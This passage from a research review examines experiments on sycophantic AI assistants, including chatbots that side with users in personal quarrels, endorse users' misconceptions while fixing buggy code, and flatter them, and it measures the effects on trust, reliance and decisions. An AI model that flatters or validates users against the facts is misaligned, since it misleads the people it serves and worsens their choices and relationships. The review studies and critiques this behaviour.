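When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. If that holds up, claim (b) fails in the more worrying direction, because the friendly style increased reliance where people should have relied less. Low stakes can't fully explain the null result in the flood experiment, since the stakes were hardly higher in this one, which paid 10 pence for each question answered. Yazan and colleagues think warmth works on people who are uncertain. Another difference is that quiz users had to decide whether to take the chatbot's word for a fact, whereas the flood assistant offered users arguments to weigh.

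A warm style includes more than praise, so the result does not show that compliments caused the harm. Whether people checked the answers depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the chatbot's style. Some participants verified answers whatever the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, provides weak evidence in the same direction. Its 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her boss and mentor for misreporting expenses, on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for a position about 15 to 20 points from each participant's own, in a warm style, a formal style, or a style that used "we" to present the problem as shared. The average weight of advice was 0.26 for the warm chatbot, 0.19 for the formal one and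 0.14 for the one that said "we", but the differences were not significant (p = 0.25).

Oleksa calls this "an absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence", which fits the wide interval for the gap between warm and formal. It runs from about −0.08 to 0.21, so the warm style could have doubled the weight people gave to the advice or slightly reduced it. Participants rated the warm chatbot no warmer than the formal one (4.04 out of 7, against 4.37). Its instructions also told it to avoid phrases that sound sycophantic, so it was not a flatterer. People did talk longer with the warm chatbot, with a median of three turns instead of one, but those who talked longer were no more likely to move towards the advice.

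The thesis also splits participants by how confident they were in their first answers. Among the less confident half, the weight of advice was 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the formal one (p = 0.031). The more confident half showed no such gap. This matches the idea that warmth influences people who are unsure. But it was one of about sixteen comparisons, and with that many, chance alone would produce nearly one result below the usual threshold of 0.05 on average. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to be made less certain, as Oleksa recommends, and use a chatbot whose warmth people notice.

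## Advice on personal conflicts

Oleksa's participants judged other people's dilemmas. People who ask an assistant about their own quarrels usually hope for a particular answer, so they are easy to please. Two research teams have run large experiments on such conversations. The first varied whether the assistant took the user's side. The second kept the assistant the same and tried to make people trust it less, which should show whether its influence depends on their trust.

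### Taking the user's side

Cheng and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in Science in March 2026. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One post was by a man who had told his family that his wife was pregnant while they were at his brother's home for Christmas. His brother's wife, who had miscarried three weeks earlier, cried for the rest of the day after hearing the news. In all four posts used, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that took either the forum's view or GPT-4o's. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions about the conflict and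 the adviser.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to be polite and empathic in both cases.

Moral trust and performance trust come from the questionnaire that Everett and colleagues describe, scored from 0 to 7. Moral trust averages six ratings (moral, truthful, considerate, genuine, having integrity and having goodwill), and performance trust averages four (dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous). The other questions used seven-point scales. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after agreement than after criticism, with 95% confidence intervals:

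| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Performance trust | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
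| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

People trusted the agreeing adviser more on both counts and said they were more likely to use it again. They also felt surer that they were in the right and were less willing to make amends. Some described the adviser as objective, fair or honest. In the live chats, about as many people volunteered that the assistant was unbiased when it agreed with them (7%) as when it criticised them (8%).

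The live chats, which give the more realistic figures, showed smaller effects on judgment, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and have had time to make up their minds.

The results from Cheng and colleagues still probably overstate how much agreement raises trust, because they compared the agreeing assistant with one that condemned the user. Yu and Rau found that people trust critical replies less than neutral ones, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering trust rather than agreement raising it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral assistant, and report that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

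*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral assistant, which used a second pass through the model to remove validating language. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing assistant did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from criticism.

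The measure of willingness to repair also captures only intention. It averages participants' agreement that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The closest measure of behaviour is the message they wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. But participants were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, and nobody had to send the message. People who write an apology in a study may not apologise outside it, when the other person can reply.

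### A friendlier tone

The experiment with 804 people also varied style. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there". This gave four versions, and the coefficients in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint show how ratings of each differed from ratings of the plain, critical reply:

| Reply | Moral trust | Performance trust | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
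|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly, critical | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Plain, agreeing | +0.61 | +0.47 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Friendly, agreeing | +0.39 | +0.25 | +2.15 | −1.43 |

The friendly style raised moral trust in the critical adviser by 0.41 points (interval 0.04 to 0.78). For the agreeing adviser, moral trust was 0.22 points lower with the friendly style, but that drop could be chance (interval about −0.6 to 0.15). The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (−0.63, interval −1.16 to −0.10). The Science article reports this difference as −0.57, but the preprint lists that figure for people's intention to return, so one of the two is probably an error. On average across both kinds of advice, the friendly style raised moral trust by only about 0.1 points.

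Sun and Wang's results for authenticity followed the same pattern. Compliments made the chatbot seem more authentic when it held its position and less authentic when it gave way. Finding this pattern twice, with different topics and measures, makes it more believable that an ingratiating style makes an assistant seem less honest mainly when the assistant also tells people what they want to hear.

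But there is a more mundane explanation. Three of the four versions earned much the same moral trust, and only the plain, critical reply earned less. It is unpleasant to be told bluntly by a machine that you behaved badly, and this will lower ratings on a scale that includes "considerate" and "goodwill" even if nobody doubts the machine's honesty.

The rewriting also changed the content of the replies. In the pregnancy example, the plain, critical reply suggests that this sort of insensitivity may be why the sister-in-law isn't close to the family. The friendly version leaves out that remark, the cruellest in the reply, and opens by saying that it is important to be honest, "as a friend would". These changes might well raise an adviser's score for moral trust, whatever its tone.

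Style had no detectable effect on how people judged the conflict. The gap in feeling right between people who read agreement and people who read criticism was 2.07 points with the plain style and 2.00 with the friendly one. If friendliness made advice more influential, this gap should have widened. The interval for the change runs from −0.51 to 0.38, so friendliness could have weakened the advice's influence by up to about a quarter or strengthened it by up to about a fifth. For willingness to repair, the data don't rule out a friendly style increasing the advice's influence by almost half.

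This is decent evidence for claim (b), that an ingratiating style leaves reliance unchanged, where "ingratiating" means friendly. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because even the plain, agreeing replies contained compliments. For example, the one about the pregnancy called the author thoughtful. The experiment therefore compared a polite adviser with a chummy one, both of which gave praise.

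### Warning people about the assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues changed people's view of the assistant more directly. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict with an assistant that had the same instructions as Cheng and colleagues' agreeing one. About a quarter of them saw no label. The rest saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
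- The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact banner added that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The sycophancy banner lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, and the impact banner lowered it by 0.16. Each of these two banners lowered performance trust by 0.11. People also found the assistant slightly less objective and were slightly less inclined to use it again.

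The effects on people's judgment of the conflict were smaller still. A banner that worked would make the first column of this table negative and the second positive. The figures are again in standard deviations, with 95% intervals:

| Banner | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
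| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the paper's title says that labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI "but not its influence". The data don't support a claim that strong. Before collecting the data, the researchers had decided to count a banner as ineffective only if its interval stayed below an improvement of 0.15.

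For the two banners that mention sycophancy, three of the four intervals cross the threshold. The improvement in people's sense of being in the right could be as large as 0.19 or 0.20, depending on the banner, and the improvement in willingness to repair could be as large as 0.17 with the sycophancy banner. Only the impact banner's effect on willingness to repair, at most 0.09, stays within the threshold. The abstract makes the more careful claim that labelling "does not reliably reduce" the influence.

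Both of these banners also lowered people's sense of being in the right, as hoped. Assuming groups of equal size, the average change across the two is about −0.085, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.01. That is close to statistically significant, and a small real effect would not surprise me.

The 0.15 threshold is also less strict than it sounds. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, switching from a critical to an agreeing assistant changed people's sense of being in the right by about 0.64 standard deviations and their willingness to repair by about 0.26. A banner that improved each by 0.15 would undo almost a quarter of the effect on feeling in the right and more than half of the effect on willingness to repair. If the sycophancy banner's effect were at the top of its interval, it would undo about two thirds of the effect on willingness to repair.

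### Did trust fall far enough?

Even a perfectly precise null result would not show that trust is irrelevant, because the banners hardly changed it. Suppose that lowering someone's moral trust by one standard deviation made them less sure of being in the right by 0.3 standard deviations. This would be a fairly strong link. (In the flood-budget experiment, the corresponding figure for competent trust and decisions was 0.21.) The sycophancy banner should then have had this effect:

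expected change = 0.18 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

To detect the expected effect of about 0.05 four times out of five, the researchers would have needed about 5,400 people in each group, but they had about 650. They had planned for effects of 0.15 or more, which a 0.18 fall in trust could produce only if judgment changed almost as much as trust did (0.15 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.83). The observed changes, −0.08 and −0.09, are if anything slightly larger than expected. The results are about as consistent with trust affecting judgment as with it having no effect.

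Cheng and colleagues' experiment with 801 people is a better test because it changed trust more. Everyone read plain replies written by AI, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply. This raised moral trust by 1.09 points and performance trust by 0.56. Going by the published intervals, the rise in moral trust was a little over half a standard deviation, about three times the effect of the sycophancy banner.

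With the same assumed link of 0.3, people who thought they were reading a human's reply should have moved about 0.3 points further towards whichever verdict they read, widening the gap between those who read agreement and those who read criticism by nearly 0.6 points. But the gap appears not to have grown, since the published figures imply that it was about 1.5 points under either label. The margin of error on this comparison is roughly half a point, so the result counts against a link as strong as 0.3, but not against a weaker one.

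This result is better evidence than the banners that advice can keep its influence when people think less of the adviser's morals. But telling people that a reply comes from a human may also make the adviser seem less objective than a machine, and in this experiment agreement had more influence on people who thought the adviser objective. The loss of apparent objectivity could have cancelled out the effect of greater moral trust on the advice's influence.

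### Why influence might survive distrust

If influence does outlast trust, one possible reason is that people distrust an adviser on reflection but keep their first, favourable reaction. In support, Ibrahim and colleagues cite Chan and Sengupta's work on flattery, in which students read a department store leaflet that praised their taste in clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, most readers knew the store wanted to sell them something.

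Some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the store, and others had as long as they liked. The quick answers were far more favourable, including on the store's sincerity, according to Chan and Sengupta's Hong Kong university (HKUST, 2010). The two researchers took quick answers as a sign of an implicit attitude, one that people hold without being aware of it.

In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. The flattering store's coupon was the choice of 54% of those who chose straight away and 80% of those who chose three days later. On this account, the considered judgment fades while the pleasant feeling remains, so people answering a questionnaire straight after a conversation would be at their most sceptical.

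Participants were also less susceptible to the flattery after writing about a trait they valued in themselves, and more susceptible after writing about one they wanted to change. Someone describing a quarrel in which they may have behaved badly is probably closer to the second group, which would make flattery more effective in conversations about personal conflicts.

There are reasons for caution. HKUST mentions that one of the flattery studies had 55 participants, and with groups that small, a gap between 54% and 80% would be barely distinguishable from chance. Answers given in five seconds may be less careful rather than reflect a separate attitude. *Of Two Minds*, a report on replication attempts, says that a striking demonstration of the wider theory, in which people liked someone explicitly while disliking them implicitly, failed to replicate in 2018. The findings may also not apply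 to personal conflicts, since choosing a coupon is very different from deciding whether to apologise to your sister.

Agreement may also work by making people feel understood, which a warning does not change. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* assigned 1,364 people in the US to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the assistant and from people close to them.

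People usually preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the agreeing assistant than among those who used the neutral one. Feeling understood by the assistant statistically accounted for 59% of this difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These shares overlap because the researchers estimated each factor separately. Greater certainty did not explain the difference, and people who used the agreeing assistant were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one.

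In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective. So people can like an adviser for reasons that have little to do with its judgment.

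This is partly consistent with the warning experiment, in which the banners did not detectably reduce people's sense that the assistant understood, validated and cared for them. But the banners did slightly reduce people's intention to use it again, so feeling understood cannot be the only reason people return. The three-week experiment suggests why people return to an agreeing assistant, but it provides little evidence about why they believe its verdict on a quarrel. The mediation figures are also only correlations.

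A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve hidden attitudes or warm feelings, is that users rarely hear the other person's point of view. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeing assistant raised it in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical one did. A warning gives users a reason to discount the assistant's approval, but it doesn't tell them how the other person saw things. Users who heed the warning and ignore everything the assistant said are left with their own account of the quarrel, which probably favoured them from the start.

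Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask for people's views before the chat and gave everyone an agreeing assistant, so they could not tell how much the agreement influenced people and so how much a warning could help. Asking beforehand and giving some participants a neutral assistant would show whether the warning banners failed to counter that influence or people had kept their original opinions.

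## Tasks and decisions where the AI leans towards the user's view

Personal conflicts have no agreed right answer, so the experiments on them could show that people felt surer of themselves but not that they were mistaken. When the task is to repair a faulty program or estimate a tax bill, researchers can check the result and see whether an assistant that leans towards the user's view does any damage, and whether users blame the assistant for it.

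### Bad advice that most people did not notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to fix two programs, one that predicts who has a high income and one that predicts wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

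Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read the user's messages and told the chatbot which of the user's beliefs were wrong. The researchers instructed the highly sycophantic chatbot to go along with those beliefs. The other chatbot had no such instructions and tended to correct the user. The researchers meant to vary agreement, not flattery, and both chatbots are pleasant in their example. The sycophantic one tells a mistaken user that the insight is "well-founded", while the other opens with an unearned "Great idea" and then corrects the mistake.

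Participants achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). They also rated 12 statements about each program before and after the chat, from −100 for certainly false to 100 for certainly true. Their mistaken beliefs moved towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot but did not change significantly with the sycophantic one. The researchers say that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but these results fit a weaker claim, that the sycophantic chatbot did not correct them.

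Two of the researchers then classified how participants used the advice in every session. Participants relied on the two chatbots about equally often (p = 0.83), and a similar share of their questions contained misconceptions (p = 0.52). But over-reliance, which here means acting on bad advice, made up 47% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other.

That gap reflects the advice more than the users. The researchers identified over-reliance when a user asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it, and the user then made an unsuitable change to the program. A chatbot that corrects mistakes therefore gives even credulous users few chances to over-rely on it. One of the two researchers had also run the sessions and had already formed impressions of how the chatbots affected people. For claim (b), that an ingratiating style leaves reliance unchanged,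 the most important finding is that people relied on both chatbots about equally overall. Their results still differed greatly, so stable reliance is not reassuring if the advice has become worse.

### Why the chatbot paid no penalty

Participants' ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. When the researchers asked them to compare the chatbots, 17 of the 24 participants described nothing that resembled sycophancy. Five of those 17 noticed another difference, such as formatting or depth of explanation.

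Undeserved agreement lowers users' trust in an assistant's integrity only if they notice it, and it is easy to miss because agreement with a false belief looks the same to the believer as agreement with a true one. The reader with the credit card debt can tell that the compliment is unearned, but a novice who has misdiagnosed a program has nothing to check the chatbot's approval against. One participant said that wrong information is easy to identify "if you are well-versed in the field".

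Users also have to attribute the problem to the assistant. Two participants blamed themselves instead, so the chatbot's reputation did not suffer. One did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and attributed this to having asked uninformed questions. The other thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions had not been open-ended enough.

Users could even rate the less sycophantic chatbot lower for being right. One participant was sure that a program was not overfitting, or learning the quirks of its training data too closely. When the chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting, the participant ignored the correction and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of it. By contrast, trust in Carro's sycophantic chatbot fell significantly only among people who saw the correct answers.

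A sample of 24 supports some of these findings much better than others. The researchers chose it to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the chatbots. The difference in performance was clear, but its size is uncertain. Based on the published test, the true gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 72 percentage points.

The similar ratings are weaker evidence. With so few people, the margin of error on each comparison is about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so the sycophantic chatbot may have seemed somewhat less reliable without the difference reaching significance. The share of such students who would notice the sycophancy could be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The questionnaire also had no item on honesty, and the closest was "I can rely on the chatbot". The experiment shows that sycophantic agreement can do harm without most users noticing it,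 but not that perceived integrity stayed the same.

The harm also depends on whether users reveal their own theories. In pilot tests, people who only asked what was wrong with the code gave the sycophantic chatbot little to agree with, and the two chatbots behaved much alike. The researchers therefore had participants write down their theories about the errors before the chat and encouraged them to start from those.

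### Biased advice that drew people together

Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), asked for people's views before the chat and had people make some decisions without an assistant. Their 1,510 participants each faced 10 of 30 decision problems, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund and how much tax somebody owes. Most problems involved real payments. The researchers took the problems from an existing collection, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

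For each problem, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes to one of two assistants. The baseline assistant resembled ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Participants could edit the opening message, which gave the assistant their leaning.

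To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed the arguments on each side of each problem and had a language model record which ones the assistant raised. The baseline assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. It was also more flattering than critical in all 30 problems. Its bias was about average for current models, judging by how 54 other models answered the same opening messages.

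The main outcome was polarisation, the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned towards a higher answer and people who had leaned towards a lower one. Here it is in standard deviations:

| Assistant | Arguments that favoured the user's leaning | Gap in final choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.03 |
| Baseline | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | 1.00 |

The baseline assistant narrowed the gap between people who had leaned high and people who had leaned low by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth (95% interval 0.15 to 0.28). The first group chose lower than they would have alone, and the second chose higher. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems. The clearest exception was how much to pay for two bags of coffee, where the assistant seemed to widen the gap (p = 0.054).

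Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people further apart.

### How a biased adviser can moderate a choice

The most likely explanation is that people have already thought of many of the arguments for their own side. In one problem, people decided how many dull counting tasks to do at 25 cents each. Suppose someone leans towards doing a lot of them and has thought of four reasons to do so and none against. The assistant then offers five arguments in favour and three against, which is roughly the baseline bias. If the person already knew four of the five favourable arguments, they have learned one new reason to do more tasks and three to do fewer, and may sensibly cut back.

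If the assistant offers six arguments in favour and two against, and the person learns two new reasons on each side, their choice should barely change. The more sycophantic assistant came close to this, leaving the gap almost unchanged. The interval runs from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04, so any polarising effect was small.

Other results support the idea that people learned something. On problems with a correct answer, people who talked to the baseline assistant made smaller errors than those who decided alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also became more certain that their choice was right for them. Among people who made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and so had more to learn, the gap narrowed by 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.19, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.14).

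Flattery is unlikely to have irritated people into changing course, because the more sycophantic assistant would then have narrowed the gap most, and it narrowed it least. Extra time to think is also unlikely to explain the result, since both assistants gave people time to reconsider and only the baseline one brought their choices closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users may also discount friendly advice, as an employer discounts top grades from a school that gives them to everyone, but they did not test this separately.

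*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is more pessimistic and treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. An assistant that selects evidence to match a user's belief gives that user a biased sample. If the user assumes the sample is fair, their confidence can rise without their belief becoming more accurate. In the counting example, this would happen if the assistant offered eight arguments in favour and none against.

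The two accounts are compatible because the harm a bias does depends on how much contrary information still reaches the user. Even Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant supported the other side with almost a quarter of its arguments. The sycophantic chatbot in *Invisible Saboteurs* was closer to completely one-sided, since it was instructed to endorse the beliefs the user most needed to correct.

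### What a sycophancy score leaves out

Sycophancy benchmarks measure how far a model's replies lean towards the user. Whether that leaning harms people's decisions also depends on what they would have done otherwise. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made more accurate decisions with a measurably biased and flattering assistant than alone. A high sycophancy score alone therefore does not show that an assistant makes decisions worse.

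Compared with the baseline assistant, the more sycophantic one still lost most of the moderating effect, made people more certain, and reduced errors by less, although not every analysis found a significant difference in errors. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026), 31 people discussed moral dilemmas with an AI. Sycophantic replies likewise made them more confident, and also less open-minded, even though they found the conversations unproductive. Conlon and Schwardmann did not include an assistant with less bias than the baseline, so their results can't show how much better a more balanced one would have been.

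Moderation is not always an improvement either. There is no basis for calling $1.50 sent to a stranger a better decision than $2. The stakes were also small, and few people have much pride invested in a portfolio exercise. Quarrels with relatives, like those in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, involve higher stakes and more pride.

Of the parts of sycophancy, the balance of arguments best predicted changes in people's choices, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This is the most useful result for claim (b). It is only a correlation, because the researchers never varied flattery by itself, but it fits the flood-budget experiment, which found no effect on decisions.

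### Approval is a poor guide to influence

In ratings after each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline one, and they were slightly less keen to use it again (p < 0.10). The researchers did not ask about trust or honesty, so these results may reflect a loss of perceived integrity, but they could also arise if people simply learned less from the sycophantic assistant.

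Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did ask about trust. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions or none at all. The objective version put accuracy first and skipped unnecessary praise, while the other two validated the user mildly or strongly. Each of 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version. In a separate test without participants, the researchers repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The first column of figures shows how often it ended up with the correct answer, and the others show the share of policy discussions with each result:

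| Version | Correct after challenges | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| No instructions | 60% | 38% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 36% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 39% | 26% | 10% |

The objective version resisted pressure best, but people trusted it about half a point less than the uninstructed version on a five-point scale. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one.

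The lower trust in the version that avoided praise does not clearly contradict claim (a), that an ingratiating style lowers perceived integrity. That version also disagreed more, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. Their trust question also asked about "the information and reasoning" that the assistant provided, rather than its honesty.

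The results and Conlon and Schwardmann's ratings together suggest that ordinary assistants are already about as agreeable as people want. Yu and Rau similarly found that trust was highest for neutral or politely supportive replies.

People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions of the assistant (p = 0.67), but the direction of the changes differed. With the uninstructed version, about three quarters of the changes made an opinion stronger, compared with about half with the objective version. Naveed and Fain report these proportions only descriptively, but the difference shows how counting changed opinions can miss an effect of the assistant's manner.

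In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5. The null result is more informative here because the intervals rule out differences from the uninstructed version of more than about 0.2 points in final quality. But the emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, so many participants may have needed little help.

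### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive people found an assistant with how much it changed their views. The 616 UK participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The assistant was told to hold one position, told to hold the opposite one, or not told to take a side. A control group recorded their views without talking to an assistant.

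Compared with the control group, the assistant that argued "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points toward its view, and the one that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points in the opposite direction. Participants rated the two as similarly persuasive, so those ratings would not have revealed the difference in influence.

The researchers also had a language model judge whether the assistant was sycophantic in each conversation. They counted it as sycophantic if it reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, including by softening its disagreement until the user's position was effectively uncontested. The assistant was sycophantic in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on its instructions. Participants in those conversations found the assistant more persuasive, felt it was more aligned with them and enjoyed the experience more. Sycophancy was not associated with a change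 in their opinions.

This seems to be what claim (b) predicts, but the evidence is weak. Only about 40 conversations were free of sycophancy, so the 95% interval for the association is wide, running from about −0.54 to 0.44 points, and includes an effect as large as that of arguing "too far". If sycophancy made each assistant more convincing, it would also have lowered scores in one group and raised them in another, and the two changes could have cancelled out in the average. Frantzi and colleagues did not assign sycophancy at random either, so people who were easier to agree with may have had different conversations from the start.

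### Separating the answer from the praise

An unfinished MIT project by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo could avoid several of these problems. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Numerical sycophancy moves an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. Verbal sycophancy is flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone, whatever the answer. The researchers plan to measure both in leading models, test how far each shifts people's opinions, and then examine whether people make better or worse decisions.

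Take again the user who values a house at $300,000, and suppose that the assistant's honest estimate is $400,000. Varying the two kinds of sycophancy separately would give four replies, illustrated here with invented wording:

| | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest figure | "I estimate $400,000." | "You have a superb eye for property! I estimate $400,000." |
| Shifted figure | "I estimate $350,000." | "You have a superb eye for property! I estimate $350,000." |

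Comparing the two replies in the same row would isolate the effect of flattery and so test claim (b) directly, while comparing the two in the same column would isolate the effect of the distorted answer. If users rely on the advice equally in every case, giving it a weight of 0.4, they end up at $340,000 after the honest figure and $320,000 after the shifted one, which is $20,000 further from the honest estimate.

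Flattery might help users who tend to dismiss good advice, a problem LaMontagne calls under-reliance. If a compliment raised the weight of advice to 0.6, users who saw the honest figure would end up at $360,000, closer to the honest estimate than without the compliment. Users who saw the shifted figure would reach only $330,000, so more reliance would not make up for the distorted answer.

The design can also show whether the two kinds of sycophancy interact. If Sun and Wang's pattern for compliments and agreement also holds for estimates, flattery should reduce the weight of advice mainly when the figure has shifted. But a user who sees only $350,000 cannot know that the unshifted figure was $400,000, and so may not notice the shift, just as participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* missed most of the sycophancy.

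The researchers ask participants how much sycophancy they recognise and how confident they were at the start, so they can check whether flattery works differently on people who recognise it or who were unsure to begin with. To test claim (a) as well, they would need to ask after each of the four replies how honest the assistant seemed.

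## Designing for calibrated trust

A developer who learns that flattery lowers trust in an assistant cannot tell from this alone whether users are worse off. Lower trust might help users who accept too many wrong answers, but it would harm those who already reject good ones.

### Trust that matches what the system can do

Engineers studied this problem long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controls, describes cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

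Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. People who trust a system more than its capabilities warrant (overtrust) may rely on it when they shouldn't, which is called misuse. People who trust it less than its capabilities warrant (distrust) may turn down help they would have benefited from, which is called disuse.

They add two further requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. Someone who trusts every assistant equally, whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment, as when someone trusts an assistant about tax but not about a family quarrel. A user can have the right amount of trust on average and still be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

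Where answers are right or wrong, two rates describe reliance:

- over-reliance rate = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers
- under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users who reject an answer are right half the time by themselves. Three groups of users would get these results:

| Users | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct in the end |
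|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 90% of all answers | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 77 |
| Follow 70% of all answers | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 71 |
| Follow 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 83 |

The first group gets 72 correct by following the assistant and another 5 on the 10 questions where it rejects the assistant's answer. The second group is more sceptical and does worse. Its over-reliance rate is lower (70% instead of 90%), but its under-reliance rate is higher (30% instead of 10%), which matters more because the assistant gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The third group does best although it follows 86 answers, nearly as many as the first, because most of the answers it rejects are wrong.

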